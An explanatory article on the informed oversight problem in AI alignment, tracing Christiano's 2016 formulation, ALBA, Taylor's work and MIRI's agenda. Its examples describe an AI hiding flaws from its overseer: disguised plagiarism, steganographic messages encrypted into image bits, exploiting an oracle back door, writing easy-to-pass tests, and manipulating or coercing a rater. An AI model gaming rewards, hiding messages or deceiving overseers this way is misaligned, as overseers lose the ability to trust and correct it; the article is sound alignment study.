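# The informed oversight problem: rewarding an AI whose output may hide flaws

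## What is the informed oversight problem?

The informed oversight problem is the difficulty of rewarding an AI for good work when the AI knows things about the work that its judge does not. Suppose an AI is rewarded for writing original essays, and a careful human reader sets the reward. The AI takes an obscure essay, rewords it sentence by sentence and gets the full reward, because the reader would have to search nearly everything in print to find the source.

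The reader may be a far better writer and critic than the AI, but she doesn't know where the essay came from, which determines what it is worth. Paul Christiano, then a research associate at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, named the problem and stated it formally in early 2016. The problem belongs to AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems do what their users want. It arises there because so much AI training depends on a person or a program scoring an output.

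### Reward training and approval-directed agents

In reinforcement learning, a system produces an output and receives a numerical reward. An algorithm then adjusts the system's internal settings to make outputs like the high-scoring ones more likely. After enough rounds, the system tends to produce whatever scores well. In a video game, the reward can be the game's own score, but even that can mislead. *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016), a research agenda from the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), points out that a learner that finds a high-scoring glitch will exploit it and ignore the parts of the game that the programmers cared about.

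Essays, plans and advice have no built-in score, so people have to rate them. In TAMER, a framework that Knox and Stone described in 2009, a person rates what a learner does and the learner seeks that person's short-term approval. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), now a standard method for training chatbots, also relies on human ratings. Developers collect the ratings, fit a model that predicts them, and use its predictions to train the AI.

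Christiano was thinking of an approval-directed agent, which takes whatever action its overseer would rate most highly. His essay *Approval directed agents* appeared on Arbital, a website for explanations of mathematics and AI alignment. In it, an agent called Arthur estimates the rating that his overseer, Hugh, would give each possible action after thinking about it at length. Arthur then takes the action with the highest expected rating. A goal-directed agent instead does whatever serves its goal, so if its designers wrote the goal down slightly wrong, it has a reason to conceal the error. Christiano expected Arthur to fail more gently. If Hugh feels apathetic and rates actions superficially, Arthur will be lackadaisical too, and Hugh will probably notice.

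The drawback is that Arthur acts only on what looks good to both him and Hugh, so the weaker of the two limits the quality of Arthur's actions. At chess, for example, Arthur plays the moves that Hugh thinks are good. Christiano replies that Hugh's rating is hypothetical, and a hypothetical Hugh can have powerful computers, many assistants, hindsight and a very long time to think. Hugh can also judge small steps, such as which line of play to explore next, and let the final move follow from them. Arthur can even oversee a more powerful successor.

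Christiano's essay already contains an early form of the informed oversight problem. He concedes that Hugh might rate some actions highly because he doesn't understand them, and that an agent maximising Hugh's approval might find those actions and take them. He proposes making Arthur's internal steps approval-directed too, so that Arthur never looks for errors to exploit. This only works if Hugh can inspect and rate those steps. Christiano thought it unlikely, but possible, that developers would get intelligent agents from a search that gave them little insight into how the agents work internally. Today's large neural networks look closer to that case than to Arthur.

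### The formal statement

An agent A receives an input x, such as an essay topic, and produces an output y. An overseer B returns a score B(x, y) between 0 and 1, and training pushes A towards high-scoring outputs. U is how good the output really is by the user's standards. The problem is to design this setup so that A learns a policy (a rule for turning inputs into outputs) that maximises U "to the best of A's ability".

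That last phrase limits what is required. A poor writer meets the requirement by producing the best original essay it can, and so does an agent that makes an honest error. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Google DeepMind, 2025) makes a similar distinction. If an AI designs a new compound with no idea that it has destructive properties, the document classes this as a mistake. Informed oversight doesn't help with such mistakes, because it targets hidden flaws that A has the means to know about and B does not.

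Christiano makes three generous assumptions. He assumes that B is aligned, so it sincerely tries to score outputs in the user's interest. He assumes that the user really wants to maximise U, which sets aside the questions of what people value and how anyone could write it down. He also assumes that B is stronger and better informed than A. The problem statement is useful mainly because a problem remains even under these assumptions.

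He also allows a solution to change the reward, basing it on something other than B's plain estimate of U. A solution may also change A's design or training, as long as A stays about as effective as before. Without that condition, one could replace A with a program simple enough for B to read line by line, but its essays would be terrible.

When would plain scoring be enough? Jessica Taylor, the lead author of MIRI's agenda, answered this in a short Arbital entry; she posted as jessicat (2016), in *Informed oversight*. Her condition is that B's score must be an efficient estimate of U relative to A. "Efficient" has roughly the sense it has for market prices: A may think the score is wrong, but A cannot predict in which direction. In symbols, for every output y that A might choose,

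E[B(x, y) | what A knows] = E[U(x, y) | what A knows].

If this holds, then given A's information, the output with the highest expected score also has the highest expected value, so pursuing reward amounts to doing good work.

An overseer who knows everything that A knows satisfies the condition automatically. Let B score each output with its own best estimate, E[U | what B knows]. A cannot foresee that estimate exactly, since B knows further things, but A can average over the possibilities. If B's knowledge includes all of A's, and the two start from the same prior beliefs, the law of iterated expectations makes the average equal to A's own estimate of U:

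E[ E[U | what B knows] | what A knows ] = E[U | what A knows].

When the overseer (B) doesn't know everything the AI (A) knows, A can expect a score very different from what it believes its output is worth. Suppose an original essay is worth 1 and a copied one 0, and B has learnt that nine in ten essays of a certain polish are original. B's honest estimate for any such essay is 0.9. If A has copied one, it expects a score of 0.9 for an essay it knows is worth 0, even though B has reasoned correctly from the evidence available. If A's own original attempts are clumsier and score 0.6, training will move A towards copying. B might notice the trend and mark down polished essays in general, but then an original polished essay loses just as much as a copied one.

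Oversight is informed when the overseer, B, knows everything the agent, A, knows about how good the output, y, is. An overseer more intelligent than the agent may still lack some of this knowledge because, in the words of Taylor's entry, A "may think thoughts B does not" while choosing y.

Knowledge alone is not enough either, because B still has to turn its judgement into a sensible score. In Christiano's example from the Arbital essay, Arthur thinks a bridge has a 1% chance of collapsing and believes that Hugh knows for certain whether it will hold. If Hugh gives 1 to the best action and 0 to all others, driving across has an expected score of 0.99, so Arthur drives. This scoring fails even though Hugh knows more than Arthur, because it reflects only which action is best and ignores how much is at stake. Christiano advises rating a wrong crossing very badly and penalising excess caution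 only slightly. For example, if a safe crossing scores 1, a collapse 0 and a detour 0.995, Arthur takes the detour.

### Which of the two is smarter?

Many later accounts describe an agent that is smarter than its overseer. The original statement does not. It assumes the opposite.

The difference is easy to miss because the vocabulary overlaps. People now usually discuss these questions as part of scalable oversight, a wider field that *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) describes as the attempt to supervise AI systems that may be more capable than their evaluators. The Google DeepMind document uses "informed oversight" for the principle that overseers should know everything the AI "knew" when it produced an output and always endorse those outputs correctly. It also treats it as a serious possibility that nobody can effectively oversee a system with superhuman capabilities.

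The meaning of "scalable oversight" has also shifted. *Calibrating Conservatism* credits the scalable oversight question to *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper by Dario Amodei, Christiano and others. Yet Taylor and colleagues, also writing in 2016, took that paper's concern to be expensive human feedback. They treated informed oversight as the separate problem of supervising complex and potentially deceptive systems, whether or not feedback is expensive.

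The distinction affects how to read the evidence. A remedy that relies on B out-thinking A might completely solve Christiano's problem and still be useless against a superhuman agent. But a flaw that gets past an overseer with every advantage will hardly be easier for one with fewer advantages to catch.

### ALBA and the posts of early 2016

ALBA, an explicit proposal for building aligned AI that Christiano published in the same months, helps explain why a researcher worried about very powerful AI would assume a stronger overseer. ALBA works in rounds. A person acts as overseer and trains a weak agent. The person then consults many copies of that agent, and this combination, if all goes well, is more capable than any single copy. Christiano calls this step amplification. The amplified overseer trains a stronger agent, copies of which become part of the next overseer, and so on. In the later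 rounds the person contributes little, and the overseer is mostly AI.

So each overseer is meant to be stronger than the agent it trains, however capable the agents become. ALBA needed a training step that would produce an aligned agent whenever the overseer was aligned and stronger than the agent. If amplification also preserves alignment, the case for ALBA works like a proof by induction, starting from a well-meaning person and ending with AI far beyond human ability. The plagiarising essay writer breaks the induction, because its training rewards the wrong thing even though its overseer is aligned and stronger.

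Christiano considered this the most serious gap in the proposal, and ALBA's structure gives good reason to agree. Two other gaps were that evaluating outputs takes the overseer a lot of effort, so the agent has to learn from the small share that are scored, and that some very damaging errors are so rare that ordinary training may never include them. Work on either of those can assume that B scores an output correctly when B examines it, but the informed oversight problem is that B may not. An agent that learned to hide flaws in one round would also undermine the next, because copies of that agent make up the next round's overseer.

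Christiano developed the problem in February and March 2016, in a post called "Adequate oversight", the ALBA proposal and then "The informed oversight problem", which is dated 1 March. The reference list in MIRI's agenda dates that last post to 1 April, which cannot be right because Taylor's Arbital entry, last edited on 24 March, already recommends it as further reading.

Taylor's entry changes the set-up slightly. Christiano has a user with wishes and an overseer who shares them, while Taylor makes U the overseer's own utility function, so B is aligned by definition and she needs no separate assumption. In a follow-up post, *Informed oversight through an entropy-maximization objective*, she called the problem a serious challenge for approval-directed agents. By June, MIRI (2016) had listed "The Reward Engineering Problem" among Christiano's new posts in its newsletter. In that post, he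 treated informed oversight as one part of the broader question of how to score an agent so that its best strategy is to behave well. MIRI's agenda of that year included informed oversight among its eight topics and acknowledged Christiano's strong influence on it.

### Does every aligned AI need a solution?

Christiano suggested that the informed oversight problem matters beyond ALBA, because any efficient aligned AI might need a solution to it if reinforcement learning proves to be by far the strongest way to train AI.

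The argument is roughly that developers who want the most capable systems will use reinforcement learning, so an aligned system that keeps up with them must use it too. Reinforcement learning needs a reward, and for most valuable work the reward has to come from somebody's judgement. The system being trained will often have more information about its output than the judge does, because it carried out the computation that produced it. The developer therefore has to close this gap or risk rewarding the system for hiding flaws. An aligned system must be efficient as well as safe, since a safe system that does very little is easy to build. Taylor and colleagues cite an earlier post by Christiano for the underlying worry that if alignment methods fail to scale with intelligence, large gaps will open between what people can achieve safely and what they can achieve efficiently.

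The condition about reinforcement learning is the most obvious one to question. The main alternative is imitation, in which the AI learns to produce what a person would have produced. Some forms of imitation have the same problem. In adversarial training, a second network is trained to distinguish the AI's output from a person's, and the AI is trained to fool it. If that network can't recognize a reworded essay, it will miss the plagiarism just as the human reader did. Predicting human text avoids the problem because the score compares the AI's guess with the word a person actually wrote, so no judge has to estimate anything. Language models get their basic abilities this way, so the strongest version of Christiano's condition, in which an AI's abilities come almost entirely from reinforcement learning, has not come true. But developers add reinforcement learning afterwards to get performance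 that imitation alone did not give them, and the argument still applies to that stage.

The problem also has less force where a machine can compute U exactly. If the user wants only a formal proof of a given statement, a proof checker can verify it, so A's output can't hide a flaw. Fewer tasks are like this than it may seem. The Google DeepMind document describes a hypothetical AI that writes software and earns reward for each change that developers deploy. It learns to write efficient code along with mediocre tests that are easy to pass, and the subtle faults appear only once the software is in use. The tests are automatic, but someone still has to judge whether they test the right things.

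To a sceptical reader, the weakest step in the argument is the one from "B cannot see the flaw" to "A will have the flaw".

Training doesn't punish a flaw that B can't detect, but it doesn't necessarily reward the flaw either. In her follow-up post, Taylor pictures A choosing arbitrarily among the strategies that B rates as good, some of which happen to be bad. Training favours a hidden flaw only when the flaw makes a high score easier to get. For example, it favours plagiarism because copying a good essay is easier than writing one, but it doesn't favour hiding a secret message in a picture unless A has some separate reason to send it. Christiano's "might" is therefore about as strong a word as the argument supports. A developer who relies on reinforcement learning needs a solution for flaws that make high scores easier to get, but a weaker solution could perhaps be enough for the rest.

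## Why can an overseer smarter than the agent still miss a flaw?

An overseer smarter than the agent can still miss a flaw because it may not know everything the agent knows. If it did, it would have no trouble with hidden flaws. For one idealised kind of reasoner, being smarter does guarantee knowing everything the agent knows, but real reasoners, human or artificial, differ from the ideal in a way that breaks this guarantee.

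### When more information is enough

A perfect Bayesian starts with a probability for every way the world might be, revises those probabilities correctly whenever it observes something, and instantly works out every consequence of its observations. Suppose the agent A and the overseer B are both perfect Bayesians, and B has observed everything A has and more. Then A can't know anything about its output y that B doesn't, because two perfect Bayesians can differ only in their starting beliefs and their observations, and B's observations include all of A's.

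If they also share their starting beliefs, A's expected score for an output equals the value A expects it to have, as the law of iterated expectations guarantees. If their starting beliefs differ, an A that pursues reward will maximise

E_A[ E_B[U | what B observes] ],

where E_A uses A's probabilities and E_B uses B's. Christiano's post "Adequate oversight" treats this as a "hybrid" expectation. A relies on its own beliefs to predict what B will find, and on B's beliefs to decide what those findings are worth.

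Suppose A is considering an essay based on a disputed historical letter, and B will check the letter against an archive. A thinks there is a 70% chance that the archive supports the letter. B would value the essay at 0.9 if it does and 0.2 if it doesn't, so the hybrid expectation is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.69. A would value the essay at 0.8 and 0.2 in the same two cases, so A's own expectation is 0.62. The two numbers differ only because A and B read the same archive evidence a little differently. That difference could change which of two similarly good essays A submits. But unless A and B started with wildly different beliefs, it won't lead A to submit an essay it knows is worthless, because B has seen whatever showed A that the essay was worthless.

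A lemma in *Extrapolating Volition with Recursive Information Markets* (2026) supports the same picture from the side of decision-making. Let I be some extra information and x a choice. Then

E_I[ U(the best choice given I) ] ≥ max over x of E[U(x)].

A Bayesian expects to do at least as well by choosing after learning I as by choosing before. The choice that looked best beforehand is still available afterwards, so the best choice given I is at least as good for every possible value of I, and therefore at least as good on average. In the paper's words, a Bayesian agent "trusts a more informed version of itself". An A that cared about U would let such a B decide.

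The lemma covers only statistical information, meaning observations that narrow down which world an agent is in. It doesn't settle the separate research question of whether an agent that hasn't worked out all the consequences of its observations can trust a smarter version of itself.

### Logical facts

Suppose you multiply two secret 300-digit prime numbers and give the product to a much better mathematician. She has all the information she needs to find the primes, because the product completely determines them. You already know them because you chose them, but she would have to do an enormous calculation to recover them.

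What the factors are is a logical fact, meaning one that is found by computation, so one reasoner may have worked it out while another with the same data has not. A perfect Bayesian would know all such facts automatically. But if A and B are reasoners with limited time, B can be far more able than A, have every observation A has, and still lack something A knows.

The facts that matter most are about the particular output y that A selects. In computing y, A can learn things about it that are hard to recover from x and y alone, and one of them might be that y looks good but isn't. B may have worked out many other things in the meantime, most of them beyond A's ability. But B can't have examined every possible output in advance, and when y arrives, B doesn't know which of the many possible computations produced it.

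The iterated-expectation argument requires B to know everything A knows, including what A has computed as well as what it has observed. When B hasn't done A's computation, the argument fails, and the two estimates can differ as widely as they did for the copied essay that B rated at 0.9.

An accurate scoring record doesn't protect B either. Suppose B scores 990 of 1,000 possible water pump designs exactly right and gives 0.95 to the other ten, which are worthless. Averaged over all the designs, B's scores are too high by less than 0.01. But if the best sound design A can produce scores 0.8, and A has worked out which ten designs B misjudges, A gets its highest reward by submitting one of the ten. B's average error would be a good guide if A picked designs at random, but A picks the design that B will score highest. A doesn't need to intend to deceive anyone, because training will also strengthen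 a computation that happens to locate B's errors.

Taylor's requirement that B's score be an "efficient" estimate fails for the same reason. Arbital's *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency* argues that we should expect a superintelligence to be efficient because it can follow any line of thought that would let a person predict its error, and then correct the error. That is reasonable for a question such as the number of hydrogen atoms in a star, where both start with the same information. But when the question is about y, A can draw on the computation that produced y, and B may have no practical way to repeat that computation.

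A reader's comment below that entry offers a proof that a superintelligence would be efficient at everything. It assumes that the system never keeps a bias it knows about, and that it predicts the errors left in its own predictions better than people do. So if people can predict an error, the system can too, and will already have removed it. The assumption about being "better" is the weak step when the proof is applied to oversight. B may predict its own errors better than A does across essays in general, but A may still predict B's error on this essay perfectly, because A knows how it wrote the essay. Another comment on the page suggests reading efficiency relative to someone as being "smarter in every way" than they are, and an overseer who is only smarter overall doesn't meet that standard.

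### The disguised source

The plagiarising writer knows a logical fact of this kind about its own work. In Christiano's version, A writes a critical analysis and can draw on a library. The case is hard because B can look at only a small fraction of the library while working out A's reward, an assumption Saunders makes explicit in *Improbable Oversight, An Attempt at Informed Oversight*.

Suppose the library holds a million books and A disguises material taken from one of them. B can read a thousand books per analysis, a thousand times as many as A needed, but if B picks them at random, it has only a one in a thousand chance of finding the source. B would do better by starting with books on the right topic, but A can choose an obscure source that nobody would file under that topic.

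Taylor and colleagues make the same point with novels. They suggest that A could disguise copied text with a simple rewriting scheme. The copying would then be hard to find with a text search, but a person comparing the two novels side by side would see it easily.

B has the analysis and access to the whole library, which together are enough to show the copying. B needs no more facts about the outside world, so this isn't an ordinary gap in information. B lacks only the result of one comparison out of a million, which A has because A did the copying.

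A search engine that matches meaning instead of wording would let B catch much crude paraphrase with very little effort. This would make plagiarism, which researchers have since found in the output of real AI systems, easier for B to detect. But someone has to think of plagiarism before they can build the tool, and it doesn't help with other kinds of flaws.

### The cat picture

In the next example, B can't hope for a better search tool. A has to produce pictures of cats, and B has to make sure that A isn't using them to send secret messages. Hiding a message inside an innocent-looking object is called steganography, and digital pictures are well suited to it. A computer typically stores the brightness of each colour in each pixel as an eight-bit number from 0 to 255. Flipping the last bit changes the brightness by one step, which no viewer would notice. A picture of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels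 with three colours has three million of these last bits, enough to hold the text of a short novel.

If A wrote plain English into those bits, B could read it, so A first encrypts the message with the public key of a third party, C. A and B both know C's public key, which is enough to encrypt a message, but neither knows the private key needed to decrypt it. With a suitable encryption scheme, the encrypted message looks like random noise to anyone without the private key. In the version by Taylor and colleagues, the lowest-order bits of an honest picture would also be uniformly random, so B has no effective way to tell whether a picture's bits contain a message.

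More intelligence wouldn't help B much. Breaking good encryption takes a lot of computation, and designers choose keys long enough that even an opponent with vastly more computing power would fail. B also can't guess the message and check the guess by encrypting it, because modern schemes mix fresh random numbers into every encryption. The same message comes out differently each time, and only A knows which random numbers it used.

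As Taylor points out, B then has to give every cat picture the same score regardless of what its low-order bits contain. So B either rewards A for pictures that contain a hidden message or gives A nothing for pictures that don't.

Equal scores give A no reason to send messages, so Christiano imagined an outside attacker who benefits from them, a scenario he rightly called "outlandish". If the attacker could get A more reward for cooperating, training would start to favour pictures with messages, and B's scores would do nothing to counteract this. Without an attacker or something similar, the example shows only that B can't enforce the rule, which is a weaker point than the plagiarism case makes.

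B can also defend against this by overwriting the lowest-order bits with its own random numbers before anyone else sees the picture. This erases the message without visibly changing the cat, and it works because nobody cares about those bits. But A could move the message into things that people do care about, such as the number of whiskers or the pattern of the fur, and B can't scramble the entire picture without destroying it. Taylor and colleagues call the cat picture less plausible than the plagiarised novel, but they included it because it makes the difficulty especially clear. They put more weight on the general pattern that behaviour can depart from what was intended in many ways that are hard to detect, and that some of those departures will be harmful.

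### Sudoku and one-way functions

So far A has hidden bad work. B can also fail to recognise good work, with much the same effect on training.

Taylor's entry describes an agent, A, that submits partly completed Sudoku grids to an overseer, B. A partial grid is valuable if it can be extended to a full solution. A solves the whole puzzle, erases some of its answers and submits the rest. B is better at Sudoku than A and can find its own solutions, but most of them conflict with the squares A filled in, so B can't use them to determine whether A's grid can be completed.

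The example needs a very large Sudoku with many solutions. A newspaper Sudoku has exactly one solution, so B could solve it and compare the result with A's entries. Even if there were many solutions, a computer could complete a nine-by-nine grid from A's entries in a fraction of a second. This is hard on a very large grid because nobody knows a fast general method for deciding whether a partly filled grid of any size can be completed. A avoids that difficulty because it had the full solution before it erased anything.

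Suppose B gives a good score to any partial grid that doesn't visibly break the rules. An A that fills in squares haphazardly, avoiding only repeats in a row, column or box, will score as well as one that solved the puzzle. Solving is harder and doesn't raise the score, so training gives A no incentive to keep solving.

Taylor then replaces the Sudoku and the cat picture with two tasks that are easier to analyse. Both use a one-way function, which is quick to compute forwards and, as far as anyone knows, impractical to run backwards. Her example, which we will call O, is SHA-256, a standard function that turns any string of data into 256 bits that look random.

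In the task that mirrors the Sudoku, a string y is valuable if y = O(111x) for some x, where 111x is x with 111 written in front. A picks an x, applies the function O once to 111x and submits the result. B sees 256 random-looking bits and can't tell whether any such x exists.

In the task that mirrors the cat picture, a string is valuable if it is *not* O(111x) for any short x. A is meant to pick 256 bits at random, which will almost certainly satisfy this condition. But if A secretly chose a short x and submitted O(111x), the string would look exactly like a random one.

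The string x has to be short because there are infinitely many strings and only 2^256 possible outputs. If x could be any length, practically every y would probably equal O(111x) for some x, and no string would count as valuable in the reversed task. Taylor states the limit only for that task, but the original one needs it too, since otherwise almost any random string would qualify and A couldn't fail. If x has 128 bits in both tasks, only about one string in 2^128 comes from such an x. To find out whether a particular y is one of them, B would have to try up to 2^128 values, a 39-digit number, and would make almost no progress even if it were a billion times faster than A.

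Taylor mentions a possible fix for the reversed task, which is to reward A for generating its string in a provably random way. For example, B might supply the random bits and check that A used them. She doubts that the idea extends far beyond this task. A random string works as well as any other here, but an essay or an engineering plan is valuable because A chose its contents with care, and any of those choices could hide a flaw.

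### Who can prove what?

The two hash tasks look identical to B, which receives a string and can't tell whether it came from a suitable x. They become very different once A can say something about its output. According to a comment below Taylor's entry, the difference depends on whether A could give a short proof that its output is good or only a short proof that it is bad. The table applies this test to each example.

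| Task | Short proof that the output is good | Short proof that the output is bad |
|---|---|---|
| Partial Sudoku | The full solution | Usually none |
| Produce a string O(111x) | The string x | None known |
| Cat picture without a message | None | The message and the random numbers used to encrypt it |
| Avoid strings O(111x) | None known | The string x |
| Original essay | None | The source, placed beside the essay |

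When a short proof of good work exists, B can demand it. For example, B can give 0 to every partial Sudoku that arrives without a full solution. An honest A loses nothing, because it already has the solution. If A doesn't provide one, B can infer that A probably has none to show. B never has to solve the puzzle, only check that no row, column or box in the completed grid repeats a number. The Sudoku and the first hash task are therefore easy to repair.

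The same demand would be useless for the cat picture. An honest A can't meet it, because no short document can prove that three million random-looking bits contain no message. A dishonest A could prove that its picture does contain one by handing over the message and the random numbers it used, which would let B repeat the encryption and check the result against the picture. But A would then lose its reward, so it provides nothing. B gets no evidence in either case, and if it gives 0 to every picture without a proof of innocence, it will give 0 to all of them.

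Unfortunately, plagiarism is the same kind of case as the cat picture, and it is more realistic. Saunders assumes in his model that B can recognise a plagiarised text once it has the right set of books to compare it with. But no document can show B that an essay is original. Saunders points out that even an honest A may be unsure that its work is original, because it may not have had time to look through the whole library, which could contain a suspiciously similar book that A has never seen.

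Complexity theory, the study of how much computation a problem requires, describes this asymmetry with a class of problems called coNP. A yes-or-no question is in coNP if every "no" answer has a short proof that a computer can check quickly. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) reports a 2025 result by Yao that in some settings, checking whether an AI's policy meets a strict safety requirement is coNP-complete, meaning that it is as hard as any problem in coNP. In such a setting, one example of the policy breaking the requirement can be enough to prove that it is unsafe, but some safe policies will have no short proof of safety unless coNP is the same as another class, NP, and most specialists believe the two are different. The result concerns an AI's entire policy in the worst case, while B scores one output at a time and may get outputs that are easier to check. B still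 faces the same kind of difficulty, which suggests that the cat picture is less of a special case than it seems.

According to the comment below Taylor's entry, realistic outputs will usually come with many arguments both for and against them, so most real work won't fit on just one side of the table. If the output is a business plan, A will readily explain its strengths, and B can expect to hear about them without much effort, but A would rather not mention the weaknesses. The comment therefore restates the whole problem as how to elicit the negative arguments, and several of the proposed solutions are attempts to make A supply the proof that its own work is bad.

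### The oracle model

Christiano's toy model avoids words such as "smart" and "original", which leave room for doubt about what the examples establish. In the model, A and B can both query an oracle O, a black box that takes in a string of bits and returns another string. Neither can see how the box works, so they can learn an answer only by querying it. The model counts how many queries each of them needs and doesn't count any other thinking. Being smarter just means being able to make more queries.

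A receives a 10-bit input x and has to return a 100-bit output y. For example, the task might require O(y) to begin with x. Ten bits can take 2^10 = 1,024 values, so a random y has a 1 in 1,024 chance of working. An honest A tries random strings until one works, which takes about 1,024 queries on average. B can check the answer with one query, by comparing the first ten bits of O(y) with x.

To cheat, A picks any 80-bit string z, appends x twice to make 100 bits, and returns y = O(zxx). This takes one query. For the cheat to pass B's test, the oracle needs a back door. Whenever y is the oracle's answer to a string of the form zxx, O(y) begins with x. Everywhere else the oracle behaves randomly. The user wants a string found by honest search, so U is 1 for those strings and 0 for strings produced using the back door.

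Suppose A can make at most 100 queries per task. Honest search then succeeds only about 9% of the time, so an honest A's average score and the average value it delivers are both about 0.09, the best it can do within that limit. A cheating A scores 1 every time but delivers no value, so training on B's scores will strongly favour cheating.

B could try to allow for the possibility of cheating. Of the strings that pass the test for a given x, roughly 2^90 are ordinary and 2^80 came through the back door, so only about one in a thousand is bad. If B knows only this about where y came from, its best estimate of U is about 0.999. That is accurate for a string picked at random from those that pass, but completely wrong for the string A made, much as B's scores were wrong for the ten bad pump designs.

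If B also knows A's budget, it will suspect an agent that succeeds every time when honest search would succeed once in eleven attempts. But marking down everything A submits would penalize honest search as much as cheating, as it did with the polished essays. To treat the two differently, B has to tell from a single y whether A used the back door to produce it.

To do that unaided, B has to search for z. Trying all 2^80 possible values at a billion queries a second would take about 38 million years. An overseer with a million queries for each output could find roughly a thousand honest answers to the same task, so it is far more capable than A by any ordinary standard. But its chance of exposing the cheat is less than one in a billion billion. Extra capacity would close the gap only briefly, because if z and y each become ten bits longer, B's search takes 1,024 times as many queries, while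 A's cheat still takes one.

Flaws are probably easier for B to catch in real tasks than in this toy model. The model relies on a back door deliberately built into the oracle, which leaves no trace in y, whereas a reworded book usually keeps some trace of its source, such as an odd choice of examples or a copied error. The model shows that superior ability can't guarantee that B catches a flaw, but no toy model can establish how often such flaws occur in practice.

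If someone tells B the value of z, B no longer has to search for it. B asks the oracle for O(zxx), compares the answer with y, and knows after one query that A cheated. In the plagiarism case, z corresponds to the title of the book that A copied. A knows z because A chose it, but under plain scoring A has an incentive to hide it, since revealing it would lower A's score from 1 to 0.

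## What did MIRI's 2016 agenda say about the problem, and what became of it?

An agent often holds the one piece of information that would expose a hidden flaw, such as the title of the book it copied. In July 2016 MIRI made it a research goal to train agents to help their overseers with such information. Taylor and colleagues placed informed oversight third among the eight topics in their agenda and used it as one of two example questions in the abstract. MIRI planned to spend half its research time on the eight topics. A year later the lead author and one co-author had left, and none of the results MIRI went on to highlight concerned informed oversight.

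### Two aims and eight topics

The agenda aims to find better ways of turning what people want into an objective a machine can pursue, and to build systems that stay safe even when that objective is slightly wrong. Taylor and colleagues give the example of a system that plans research into a cure for Parkinson's disease. Its operators might approve if it rented computers to search through possible remedies, but they might not if it spread robotic laboratories that ran experiments quickly while severely damaging the biosphere.

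The eight topics are:

1. Inductive ambiguity identification: noticing when the training data leave a case undecided, and asking a person.
2. Robust human imitation: copying how people do complex and difficult tasks.
3. Informed oversight: acting in ways that help an intelligent overseer assess the system's performance.
4. Generalizable environmental goals: pursuing goals about the world instead of about sensor readings.
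5. Conservative concepts: learning concepts that exclude highly unusual cases.
6. Impact measures: reaching a goal with few side effects.
7. Mild optimization: stopping when the result is good enough.
8. Averting instrumental incentives: having no default reason to deceive the operators or compete for resources.

MIRI required solutions to work on systems far more capable than any that existed. It considered a method unsatisfactory in the long term if it relied on the system not knowing a discoverable fact or not thinking of a particular strategy. This rules out most patches for hidden flaws, such as a plagiarism detector that compares only wording.

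### From imitation to approval

The agenda turns to informed oversight after robust human imitation because training an AI to earn human approval might achieve what imitation can't. An AI that does only what a trusted person would do, given time to think, is fairly safe. But to imitate an engineer designing a new type of jet engine, the AI may need a detailed model of her psychology, and Taylor and colleagues suspect that learning such a model could be much harder than learning to design engines.

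If the AI instead seeks her approval, it can design the engine in its own way, and she only has to recognise a good design. MIRI's *New paper*, the post that announced the agenda, places informed oversight between two extremes. At one extreme, a highly capable system pursues goals on its own, which makes strong safety guarantees very hard to get. At the other, a system only copies people, which gives up some of the benefits of advanced AI, and strict copying probably can't work efficiently. MIRI wanted systems between these extremes that choose their own actions but help their operators understand the reasons.

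This depends on whether a smarter agent, given time to deliberate, can oversee a simpler one. Taylor and colleagues argue that it can't always, because some bad actions, such as disguising a copied novel or hiding a message in a cat picture, are "easier to execute than they are to detect".

They notice a similar weakness in adversarial imitation. If the second network can assess grammar but not content, A learns to write grammatical answers that may not be correct.

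The agenda changes Christiano's question slightly. He wanted A to produce the most valuable output it could. Taylor and colleagues ask how to train A to take good actions that an overseer can assess accurately, and the best action may be hard to assess. If A wrote only essays so simple that B could check every sentence, B's scores would be accurate, but A might be capable of much better essays. Taylor and colleagues didn't want safe systems to fall far behind efficient ones, so they presumably wanted assessable actions with little loss of quality, though they don't say how much loss is acceptable.

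### Transparency research in 2016

One way to help B is to let it inspect A's internal workings, so that it can judge A's reasons as well as the output. Taylor and colleagues surveyed the methods then available for doing this.

Some researchers had begun to visualise what neural networks represent internally. Others treated the trained system as a black box, including Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, whose method explains one decision by a classifier by fitting a simple weighted sum to its behaviour on similar inputs. The largest weights show which features mattered most. Letham and colleagues built models simple enough to read in full, such as a short list of rules for a medical prediction. In work on robots and other learners, Thomaz and Breazeal sped up training by showing a human trainer the actions the learner was most likely to take next. Li and colleagues tried similar techniques with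 TAMER, the framework in which a learner seeks a person's approval, and got mixed results.

Taylor and colleagues called more transparent systems a good first step, but thought it was unclear whether black-box methods would scale to highly capable systems. None of the work dealt with a system that might manipulate its supervisors or evade their checks. Researchers also didn't know yet what kind of guarantee would justify trusting an overseer's assessment.

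In the essay case, a list of the input features that mattered would show B that the essay topic mattered, which is true whether A wrote the essay or copied it. Rules that B could read in full would reveal much more, but nobody knows a short list of rules for producing good essays.

### What should the report contain?

The agenda's main proposal, which comes from Christiano, is for A to return a report z along with its output y. If y is a story, z could list the works that the story refers to or copies from. Taylor and colleagues want the report to be as informative as possible, even when it reveals plagiarism and so keeps A from getting a high score.

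A list of sources would help B detect plagiarism but not steganography, because a picture with a hidden message may not copy anything. To detect the message, B would need to know how A chose the lowest-order bits. The designers could ask for both kinds of information, but only because they have thought of both offences. Taylor and colleagues then supposed that the system could also commit a third offence that nobody had considered. They did not know what kind of report would be open-ended enough for B to catch all three.

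A could report to B by filling in a questionnaire, which is easy to read but covers only the offences its designers listed. Prose can describe any offence, but B can't tell what A left out. A complete record of A's computation leaves nothing out, but it may be so long that the flaw is no easier to find there than in y. A useful report therefore has to be selective, and A has the knowledge needed to make the selection. So we can't choose a format without also working out how to give A an incentive to inform B.

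Taylor and colleagues suggested studying the two together. Researchers would look for a sufficient space of reports and a way to train A on a mixed objective, which rewards A both for output that B scores favourably given the reporting mechanism and for a report that B finds informative given the output.

### The talk for a general audience

In August 2016 Taylor presented the agenda at EA Global, an effective altruism conference. MIRI's *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk* is a written version of the talk. Informed oversight was the first of six problems, titled "Actions are hard to evaluate". In her example, a person rewards an AI for the stories it writes. The stories stand in for more serious outputs, such as a plan for curing cancer.

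Taylor described three ways this could fail. A system much smarter than the person might manipulate or coerce her into giving a bad story a high score. A less intelligent system might plagiarise. Even a system below human level might hide a secret message in the story, because the work of detecting a message can grow exponentially while the work of hiding it grows far more slowly.

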